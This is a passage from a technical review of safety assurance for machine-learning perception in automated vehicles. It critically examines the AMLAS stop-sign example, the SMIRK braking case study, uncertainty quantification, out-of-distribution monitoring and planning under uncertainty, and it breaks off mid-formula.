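Even the clear version has the same weakness as the 95% requirement. At ten frames per second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 frames, so a 1% rate means 360 false detections. If the car brakes only after three detections in a row and the errors are independent, it will make a false stop about once every 28 hours. But if a red advertising board causes 20 false detections in a row each time it comes into view, the same 1% rate produces 18 false stops an hour. Counting false stops on long recordings without stop signs would show which case is closer to the truth.

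### One score for three requirements

In the second stage, the team translates these requirements into quantities it can measure on a network. The network's box in an image has no position in metres, so developers compare it with a box that a person has drawn around the sign. Their usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if its IoU is high enough. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the network finds. Average precision combines the two over all settings of the network's confidence threshold, and mean average precision (mAP) usually averages this over several classes or IoU limits.

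Hawkins sets a mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs to cover all three safety requirements. A single score makes it easier to compare many candidate networks, but it lets a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. For example, a detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the other 10% has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although it can't reach 95% detection at any confidence threshold.

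The report states that the team has to justify the 0.90 against each safety requirement. For position, the team has to show that a box which violates the 1.2-metre limit will also fail the mAP test, since otherwise a detector could pass with signs in the wrong place. The report mistakenly gives the converse, that the team should show that a box bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit.

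A detector can pass an IoU test and still misplace a distant sign. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears about nine pixels wide at 80 metres. A box one pixel too small in both width and height still has an IoU of about 0.8, which many tests would accept. If the car estimated distance from the size of the box, it would place the sign nearly ten metres too far away. Lidar or a map could correct this, but the evidence for the 1.2 metres would then have to include whichever one is used. The simplest remedy is to report missed signs, false detections and position errors separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

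A second requirement is that the mAP must stay at 0.90 across a set of conditions. The report lists four levels each of rain and fog (none, low, medium and high), glare from three angles or none, and normal, bright or dark surroundings. Signs may also be up to 50% hidden and have minor or severe damage. The words "low" and "high" still need definitions, because a tester in London and one in the Scottish Highlands may disagree on what counts as heavy rain.

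### German images for a British car

The third stage sets requirements for the data, because the training examples take the place of a specification. Paterson and colleagues group these requirements under four properties: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The example uses roughly 52,000 camera images of 43 classes of sign on German roads, for a vehicle that will drive in the United Kingdom.

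| Property | Requirement | How the BSI example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Staff remove images of signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labelling staff and random checks |
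| Balance | Equal numbers of images for each type of sign | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, and surplus speed-limit signs left out |
| Completeness | Images for each viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images fill the gaps, for instance in heavy rain |

The German origin of the images may not matter much for the stop sign itself, because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. The surroundings differ more, since German stop signs usually stand to the right of the lane and British ones to the left. Removing foreign signs also does not add British ones, so the network is not trained on the British shopfronts, roadworks and advertising that it must not mistake for a stop sign.

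It is also unclear whether the training images match the camera's position on the car. According to a footnote in the report, representative images should reflect that position, but the justification covers only performance and resolution. The development team also starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, where the camera may well have been higher. Testing the detector on a few thousand British images, taken with the target car's own camera and kept out of training, would resolve most of these doubts. If it scored about as well on them as on the German images, the foreign data would be a minor issue.

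Completeness is much harder to achieve. The listed conditions produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images cover 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class, so some combinations would have no image of a stop sign even if the images were spread evenly. Some combinations are impossible or very unlikely, which leaves fewer to cover, but the developers also set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, and photographs taken on ordinary drives mostly show ordinary weather.

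In the report, the team fills the gaps with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and staff check random samples. The synthetic images make the training data more varied, but they can weaken the tests. If the same software generates the rain in both the training and verification images, the network may learn what that software's raindrops look like, and would then do well in the test but badly in real rain. To rule this out, the team could compare the network's results on real and synthetic rain of the same intensity.

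### Choosing a model

The network in the example is a version of YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of fast object detectors. The team trains many candidates, tests them on the internal data and keeps those that meet both requirements. It then chooses one for which no other candidate has both fewer misses and fewer false detections. Several candidates usually qualify, so someone has to decide how many false detections are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The development log records this decision and the reasons for it. For a reviewer, the log partly replaces the design documents of ordinary software, although it describes how the team arrived at the network rather than how the network works.

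### Does synthetic fog stand for real fog?

People outside the development team prepare the verification data for the fifth stage. They deliberately over-represent hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. In the BSI example, fog is the main concern because of the vehicle's sensors, and the aim is to show that the detector performs at least as well in fog as a competent human driver.

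The report relies on a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which searches for the level of artificial haze at which a network starts to misclassify an image. The search begins halfway between a clear image and solid haze, then halves the remaining range at each step. At every level it tries, each pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε runs from 0, a clear image, to 1, a solid block of colour. According to Hawkins, the selected model keeps a mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

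It is doubtful whether this result comes from a stop-sign detector. The report calls the model "3b", and the DeepCert experiments also include a model 3B, which sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into seven German speed limits. That model doesn't draw boxes, and none of its classes is a stop sign. In the AMLAS paper, Paterson and colleagues call their version of the plot an "illustrative example". The BSI figure is probably an illustration too, which is reasonable in a teaching example, but the text presents it as a verification result.

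Suppose, however, that the result were real. Its meaning would depend on how a haze level of 0.5 compares with actual fog. The formula applies the same haze to every pixel, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard physical model, an object at distance d has a haze level of

ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V),

where V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which fog reduces contrast to 5%. For a sign at 80 metres, a level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility drops to 200 metres, the level at 80 metres is already 0.7, and the car has to come within about 46 metres of the sign before it falls to 0.5. The conversion is rough because cameras process brightness before they store an image. Still, it suggests that 0.5 would not cover the "high" fog in the requirements, or even all of the "medium".

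Fog also puts droplets on the lens and scatters headlamp light back into the camera, and the formula includes neither effect. Testing single haze levels can also miss errors. In a second DeepCert experiment, on photographs of animals and vehicles, one image was misclassified at a haze level of 0.07, classified correctly at 0.18 and misclassified again at 0.365. The test-based search found only the error at 0.365, because its halving steps never tried a level as low as 0.07. A mathematical proof found the error at 0.07 because it covers every level up to a limit, but Paterson and colleagues ran such proofs only on their small, simple networks, using 30 images for each, and not on model 3B.

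A developer could answer most of these doubts by driving the car past signs in real fog with a visibility meter on board, then comparing the failures with those in synthetic fog of the same density. The developer could also ask people to look for the signs in the same recordings, since the report sets a human standard but gives no human results. If the detector failed when visibility was below 300 metres, Hawkins sensibly suggests letting the car operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a reliable way to measure the fog.

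### Into the vehicle

The final AMLAS stage covers the changes that arise when the network moves from the developers' computers to the vehicle. In the stop-sign example, the team stores the network's parameters with less precision so that it can run on the car's small computer. This can make detection worse, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

Paterson and colleagues also require two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks whether the component meets its requirements while it runs, and the system may switch to a fallback if the component no longer meets them. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. A team that used AMLAS for a prostate cancer tool found a new hazard through offline monitoring when the tool identified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue.

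AMLAS does not set a standard for what is good enough. Its developers say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. Most of the weak points in the stop-sign example are in these areas, so they seem to reflect the state of the field more than carelessness in one report.

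### SMIRK, a complete case that anyone can inspect

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They believe theirs was the first full application by people who had not developed the method, and they published the system's code, data and safety case. A radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that look too different from the training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

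The safety case needs 34 separate documents, datasets and other items, even though the conditions are about as easy as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

SMIRK's requirements improve on the stop-sign example because one of them covers sequences of frames. In 99% of five-frame sequences, at ten frames per second, the component may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images of simulated people who did not appear in the training data.

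| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The complete component fails the requirement in the last row, which allows only 1%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but they use a limit of 3% in their results for that row.

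The published counts also suggest that misses are not independent. Within 80 metres, the network alone missed the pedestrian in 210 of 152,186 images, or 0.14%. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, around 70 times as high. With the anomaly detector, misses were more frequent, and sequences with two or more were about six times as common as they would be if misses were independent. These results come from one system in one simulator, but they support the suspicion that a per-frame rate makes a detector look safer than it is.

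The anomaly detector was needed because the network alone produced too many false positives. It removed most of these but added 2,762 missed detections, and 2,546 of them involved the same simulated person, a male construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the rate for the woman in the test set stayed at about 0.1%. The training data contained people in casual and business clothes but no construction worker, so the detector probably treated his appearance as an anomaly. This problem is serious because construction workers are common on roads, and it is not visible in the overall average. The effect could be worse in the running system, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object in all later frames.

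The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two crashes, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Braking as effective as in the first crash would have slowed the car to roughly 12 metres per second, so the short distance doesn't fully explain the result. The radar may have reported the danger late, but the test would not have revealed this because it measured only the delay between the radar's report and the brake command. That delay was zero in every scenario.

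Borg and colleagues acknowledge the system's limits. With the anomaly detector active, the network found only 78% of pedestrians at the edge of the image. They switched the detector off for objects closer than ten metres because it was unreliable there. The objects that SMIRK had to ignore were plain shapes such as cubes and cones, not things like animals or parked bicycles. All simulated people had the same radar signature. SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

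The permitted miss rate of 7% also depends on having a human driver. The hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can still brake, but it rates sudden braking for no reason as hard to control. Without a driver, the first rating would no longer hold, and the team would have to set a stricter limit. Before anyone removes the driver, Borg and colleagues recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing the results with physical tests. In their earlier work, nearly identical scenarios had led to considerably different results in two simulators.

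## Can a perception model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

SMIRK's anomaly detector was meant to catch images that the pedestrian network might get wrong, but it also rejected many pedestrians that the network had recognised correctly. A driverless car still needs a warning when its network is likely to be wrong, because nobody on board checks the network's outputs. Engineers can base that warning on those outputs, the network's past errors on held-out data, or how far a new input differs from the training data.

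### What a confidence score means

A detector attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each box it draws. The score looks like a probability, but training doesn't guarantee that it is one. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 90% of the boxes with a score near 0.9 should contain the object. Many networks are overconfident, and developers correct their scores using labelled data kept out of training. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs z by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

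p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all classes j.

With raw outputs of 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the uncorrected probability of a pedestrian is 98%. If only 88% of such boxes contain one, setting T to 2 lowers the probability to 88%.

A detector can be well calibrated even if its scores don't show which detections are wrong. For example, a detector that scores every box at 0.8 and is right about 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong boxes get the same score as its correct ones. Engineers measure how well uncertainty separates the two with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither calibration nor AUROC helps with a pedestrian the network misses completely,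 because there is no box to score.

### Several networks, or one network many times

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting values. Engineers take the average of their outputs as the estimate and the spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty:

μ(x) = (1/M) Σ f_m(x) and σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − μ(x))².

Suppose five networks put a pedestrian at 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 metres. The average is 30 metres and the variance is 0.4 square metres. Each network can also estimate the variance of the measurement noise. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, the average of these estimates is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. If that average is 4 square metres, the total variance is 4.4 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 metres. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from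 noise, so more training would hardly reduce it.

Dropout sampling, also called Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. The software randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. Developers keep this switching active when the network is in use, run the same image through it perhaps 50 times, and treat the spread of the answers as they would an ensemble's. This takes less training time than an ensemble but doesn't save computing time in the car. The spread also depends on how many units the software switches off, since switching off very few makes the answers nearly identical.

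According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, several independent benchmarks favour ensembles over approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout sampling, although the advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks. Hodge and colleagues consider both ensembles and dropout sampling inadequate for most safety-critical decisions while the system is running, but would use them for verification and in less critical systems.

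### When every network has the same blind spot

Suppose the pedestrian in the example is really 36 metres away. All five networks are wrong by at least five metres, yet they agree closely. The reason is visible if each network's estimate is written as

f_m = y + b + e_m,

where y is the true distance, b is an error that all the networks share, and e_m is the network's own error. Averaging shrinks the individual errors, which is why ensembles tend to be accurate. But b cancels out of every difference f_m − μ, so the spread contains no trace of it. With a thousand networks, the ensemble would still be wrong by b.

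Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared a ten-network ensemble with a network using dropout sampling on a different engineering problem, predicting how far a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash. He tested both on five simulated crashes not used in training. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The dropout interval contained it at every time step of all five crashes, which suggests that the intervals are somewhat too wide. Chavare reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which he says challenges the common assumption that ensembles are the best default. However, five crashes of one beam are not enough to show that dropout is the better method.

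How often the networks in an ensemble make the same mistakes depends partly on how developers train them. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and satellite images. Sometimes both networks ended up in the same basin, a connected region of parameter values that all give a low training error. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. This matters for vehicles because developers often adapt a large pre-trained network. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), networks adapted from the same starting model tend to end up in one basin, so an ensemble built this way may have little diversity.

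Different starting values can't fix gaps in the data. If no training image shows a person in a wheelchair, every network in the ensemble lacks that example. Disagreement between the networks about such a person would be a useful warning, but they may all classify the person as a shopping trolley. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, makes the general point that neither ensembles nor dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Developers therefore have to test whether the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

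### A guarantee from past errors

Split conformal prediction takes a different approach. It treats the network as a black box and sets the width of its intervals from the errors it made on held-out data:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Calculate an error score for each, such as the difference in metres between the estimated and true distance.
3. Choose the share a of misses to accept, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−a)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
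4. For each new case, report the estimate plus or minus the threshold.

With n = 99 and a = 0.1, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the threshold is 1.8 metres and the network puts a pedestrian at 30 metres, the interval runs from 28.2 to 31.8 metres.

The method guarantees that the interval contains the truth with at least 90% probability, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This holds if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 90 or lower, which keeps it within the threshold. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the shape of its errors. A poor network still gets 90% coverage, but its intervals are too wide to be much use.

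With fewer than nine held-out cases, the score needed for 90% coverage doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. For 99.9% coverage, the minimum is 999 cases. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, though a larger set reduces this variation.

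### Ninety per cent on average, fifty in fog

Suppose that a tenth of the cases are in fog, where the interval contains the truth only 50% of the time, and that coverage in clear weather is 94.4%. The overall figure is

0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% = 90%.

The 90% coverage guarantee holds overall, but in fog, where a reliable interval matters most, the interval contains the true value no more than about half the time. Setting a separate threshold for fog gives 90% coverage there too, provided the developer has enough foggy cases and the car can detect fog reliably.

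The overall guarantee fails as well if the weather changes. If half of all cases are in fog and each condition keeps its coverage, the total drops to 72%. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for such a covariate shift by giving each held-out case the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p and q are the probabilities of the input in the held-out data and in service. Here each foggy case counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each clear one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The threshold becomes the score at which the weights reach 90% of their total, including the weight of the new case. The correction costs precision, since 1,000 held-out cases with these weights are worth only about 360 unweighted ones. The guarantee requires the right weights, which is a strong assumption when x is an entire camera image instead of a weather label. It also requires that the relation between images and distances stays the same,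 and that the held-out data include all the conditions found in service. No weight can make up for missing fog. Even when all of this is true, the 90% applies to the new mix of weather and not to fog alone.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the accepted share of misses after every prediction:

a(t+1) = a(t) + γ(a − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of a = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the accepted share by 0.009 and so widens the next interval, while each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss, so in the long run the share of misses approaches 10% whatever happens to the data.

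The method requires the correct answer soon after each prediction. A car can check a second later where a tracked vehicle went, and a retailer can compare its demand intervals with sales, but a car has no such check for a pedestrian it never detected. A guarantee about the long-run average also gives only weak assurance of safety. With these settings, lowering the accepted share from 10% to 1% takes ten misses in a row, and a short run of misses at the edge of a fog bank barely changes an average over hours of clear driving.

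### Moving a threshold from clear weather into rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how well such a guarantee holds under other conditions. They trained ensembles of four networks to find cars in lidar data and used two measures of each detection's uncertainty. One increases when the networks disagree about the position and size of the bounding box, and the other increases when they are less confident that a car is present. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames.

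Patel and Jung set the threshold using Learn then Test, a method related to conformal prediction. It tries candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, and selects the last one before the first that fails a statistical test. The selected threshold meets the limit with a probability of at least 95%, but only for data like those used to select it. Patel and Jung then applied the same threshold in another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. They judged the target met if the whole interval was below the limit and missed if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

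They took thresholds set under one condition and tested them under another, switching between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. With a limit of 1%, one threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five random splits of the data. Some changes in distance led to failures in one or three of the five splits, while changes in weather led to none. With a looser limit of 10%, thresholds moved to rain or to distant cars failed in at least four splits for at least one of the two measures.

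The rain result shows why AUROC is not enough. With a threshold chosen in clear weather to meet the 10% limit, the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17% in rain, while AUROC barely moved, from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty measure separated wrong from correct detections as well as before, but the share of wrong detections before filtering rose from 33% to 42%. The filter accepted about the same fraction of those errors, so more of them got through. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

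A threshold can also meet the limit while rejecting most correct detections. The thresholds that still met the 1% limit after the move accepted at most 29% of correct detections. The planner would never have received the other 71% or more, which were detections of real cars. Because a filter that rejects everything would meet the limit, Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

These results count each frame as independent evidence, although frames from the same 20-second recording show mostly the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 comparisons gave a clear answer, and none of those concerned the 1% limit. Even if no recording contains a wrong detection that the threshold accepts, the number needed is

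n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the limit and δ the permitted chance of error. At 1%, this gives 299 recordings to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, in each condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150, of which 24 are in daytime rain. The failures are therefore warnings more than established facts. The detectors were also weak, since the nuScenes networks had completed only about half of the planned training and found 40% of the labelled cars. A better detector would probably keep more of its correct detections, but it would need at least as many recordings.

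### Comparing the input with the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether an input resembles the data the network was trained on. Hodge and colleagues divide the methods into filters, which use the network itself, and wrappers, which add a second model. The simplest filter rejects an image if the network's highest class probability is too low. It needs almost no extra computation but fails when the network gives a wrong class a high probability. A typical wrapper is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild training images. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. SMIRK's anomaly detector worked this way.

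Other methods measure the distance between an input's features and those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is a list of features, μ their average in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix. With a single feature, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 160 has a distance of 3.

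Developers can use these methods long before a car is on the road. During data collection, the methods reveal gaps in the data and wrongly labelled images. During verification, they help find kinds of input that the network has not learned well. Once the car is in service, a monitor has to detect both single strange images and slow changes in the whole stream, such as those caused by a lens that gets a little dirtier every week.

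Hodge and colleagues warn that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily unsafe. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may trigger an alarm under a black one, although the ceiling is irrelevant to avoiding obstacles. Missing an unfamiliar object is worse, and the hardest ones to detect have much the same texture and shape as familiar objects. The networks also make some errors on ordinary images, where comparing inputs alone gives a monitor no basis for raising an alarm. Few of the studies in their review report how long the calculation takes, and even fewer report the worst-case time, which matters if the car has a tenth of a second per frame.

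### SafeML

SafeML is a group of methods that monitor a model in service by comparing whole sets of data. Before release, the developer stores the distribution of each feature in the trusted training data. In service, the system collects inputs in a buffer and calculates how far their distribution has moved from the stored one. This calculation is based on the empirical cumulative distribution function F(v), the share of data points with a value of at most v (*Keep your Distance*, 2022).

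The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 20% of the training images but 70% of tonight's images have a brightness below 50, the gap at that point is 0.5, so the distance is at least 0.5. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values must shift to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature, it equals the area between the curves.

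In early SafeML work, accuracy tended to fall as the statistical distance between training and operating data grew, so the distance gives a rough indication of accuracy without labels. The user still has to choose the distance above which the model should not be trusted. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) extends the approach to forecasting models. For images, the usefulness of the distance depends heavily on which features are compared. A distance based on pixel brightness will rise at dusk, but it will hardly change when a wheelchair user appears on a sunny day, because the person changes only a small part of the brightness distribution.

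*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed limit signs, and SafeML compares the pixels of each image with those of training images from the class the network chose, separately for red, green and blue. It calculates a p-value, the share of random samples from the training images that are at least as far from the training set as the new image. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a sign that the image is out of distribution.

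The result goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by conditional probabilities, together with the vehicle's speed, its distance to the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. The network outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In one case, a vehicle travels at 40 km/h past a 30 km/h sign that the perception model reads as 60. Without SafeML, the most likely state is "fully safe", at 42%, as it is for any vehicle below the limit it has read. With SafeML's alarm, "critical ML failure" becomes the most likely state, at 54%, and the vehicle would switch to a simpler driving mode.

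The example shows that a monitor can override a reassuring but false reading, but not how often this would happen. Most of the test images were ones the network had misclassified, which does not make them out of distribution, and the study gives no overall rate of detection or false alarms. The network had correctly read two of the eight flagged cases in the study's main comparison. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard such false alarms as harmless because the fallback is safe, but that depends on how many there are. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than thousands of photographs together, so comparing the two could flag many ordinary signs.

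The rule for an alarm is also unclear. Under the formula, one suspicious colour channel is enough, but an accompanying sentence requires all three. If the p-values were accurate and the channels independent, the first rule would flag about 3% of ordinary images and the second about one in a million. The probabilities for the six states also need checking, because they implausibly make speeding look safer. When SafeML raises an alarm, the three most dangerous states have a combined probability of 88% for a vehicle below the speed limit it has read, but 83% for one above it.

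### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor with good detection rates can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is out of distribution, and that the monitor detects 95% of these frames but also flags 5% of the normal ones. In a million frames, there are 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal frames. The share of correct alarms is

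95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%.

At ten frames per second, this is about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. No car could brake for each of them. The result comes mainly from how rare the event is, so even a 100% detection rate would hardly change it.

Combining several observations helps a lot if their errors are independent. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the same monitor, assuming an unfamiliar object stays in view for at least three frames and a second monitor has the same error rates.

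| Rule for an alarm | Unfamiliar cases detected | Normal cases flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Three frames in a row, independent errors | 86% | 0.0125% | 41% |
| Three frames in a row, each false alarm recurs in the next frame with 80% probability | At most 95% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Camera and lidar monitors both flag a frame, independent errors | 90% | 0.25% | 3.5% |
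| Either monitor flags a frame, independent errors | 99.75% | 9.75% | 0.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether false alarms persist, and persistence removes nearly all of the benefit of tracking. Persistence is the more realistic assumption, as it was for the stop-sign detector. Tracking is more useful when the view changes between observations, for example as the car gets closer and sees the object from another angle. The car also keeps moving while the system waits, and at 50 km/h it travels almost three metres between the first and third frame.

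Two kinds of sensor provide better independent evidence, because a shadow that confuses a camera has no effect on lidar. But fog and heavy rain affect both, so their errors are most alike in the conditions where an independent check is needed. Requiring both monitors to agree before raising an alarm also misses some cases that one would have caught. Hodge and colleagues consider missed cases more serious than a lower AUROC in safety-critical uses, but add that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. The right balance depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm, since an emergency stop is more disruptive than slowing down a little.

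### Adding knowledge of the conditions

The share of correct alarms depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are at that moment. If 1 frame in 10 is out of distribution in dense fog, 68% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. A system that accounts for the weather can therefore treat the same alarm differently on a clear day.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine such knowledge with the network's own uncertainty for a self-parking car. They trace the causes of a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, in a fault tree, a diagram of the events that lead to the hazard alone or in combination. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network, where an "and" gate multiplies the probabilities of its causes and an "or" gate gives the probability that at least one occurs. Further nodes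 represent the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of testing and how much the detector's outputs vary under dropout sampling.

The causes also provide measurable conditions for the operational design domain (ODD). Heavy rain, for instance, starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog has five levels, the worst with visibility below 60 metres. The British stop-sign example lacked definitions like these. While the car is driving, its sensors report the current weather, light and speed, and the network calculates how much confidence to place in the detector. In principle, the network can lower that confidence when there is fog even if all the dropout samples agree, and so warn of a shared weakness that the spread of the samples would not reveal.

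The result can only be as accurate as the probabilities in the network, which at first come from expert judgement. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the method in the CARLA driving simulator, where the confidence value changes as a script changes the weather. They don't compare that value with the detector's actual errors. Their measure of completeness is also questionable because it divides the number of relevant scenes in a dataset by the total number of scenes. 500 foggy images score 0.5 in a set of 1,000 and 0.005 in a set of 100,000, although the detector has the same number of foggy examples to learn from.

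They also let software refine the limits of the ODD using simulated drives, and one of the resulting rules seems to be backwards. For one combination of heavy rain, high speed and limited lighting, it accepts visibility below about 2,600 metres and rejects anything better, assuming the fog value means visibility, as it does in their list of limits. The rule may reflect a chance pattern in a small number of simulated drives. An engineer who reads the rule would probably notice the mistake, which would be harder to spot in the parameters of a neural network.

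## How should a vehicle plan when perception is uncertain?

A warning that a detection is uncertain makes a car safer only if the planner responds appropriately. To do so, the planner needs estimates of how large the uncertainty is, what it concerns and how it will grow over the next few seconds.

### From detection to manoeuvre

Suppose the detector locates a cyclist with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and estimates her speed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of her predicted position after three seconds is √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3 metres, even if she never changes speed. The planner has to use this prediction, which may be wrong by more than a car's length, to decide whether to pass her. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of research on machines controlled by software, finds that errors carry over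 from one stage of a system to the next in many fields.

A tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, can keep track of an object through a short run of missed detections. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, all 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds. A tracker like this handles scattered misses well but gives little protection if the detector doesn't recognise that particular car.

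The planner loses much of this information if it receives only the most likely scene. For example, a van at the kerb might have a 90% chance of staying parked and a 10% chance of pulling out. In the most likely scene the van stays parked, so the planner passes it at full speed, and it would do the same if the chance of the van pulling out were 40%.

Even when a planner receives the probabilities, it tends to drive too cautiously if it looks for a single path to suit every predicted future. *RACP* (2024) describes an alternative, contingency planning, which prepares a separate trajectory for each outcome. The car could slow down slightly now, then pass or brake once the van's movement shows which outcome is happening.

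### Limiting the probability of a collision

A chance constraint sets an upper limit ε on the probability that a plan leads to a collision:

P(collision) ≤ ε.

*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) recommends this approach over guarding against every position another driver has any chance of reaching, which could keep a car from ever merging into dense traffic.

Suppose perception puts an obstacle 40 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and ε is 1 in 1,000. The planner subtracts a margin and drives as if the obstacle were at

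d = 40 − 2k metres,

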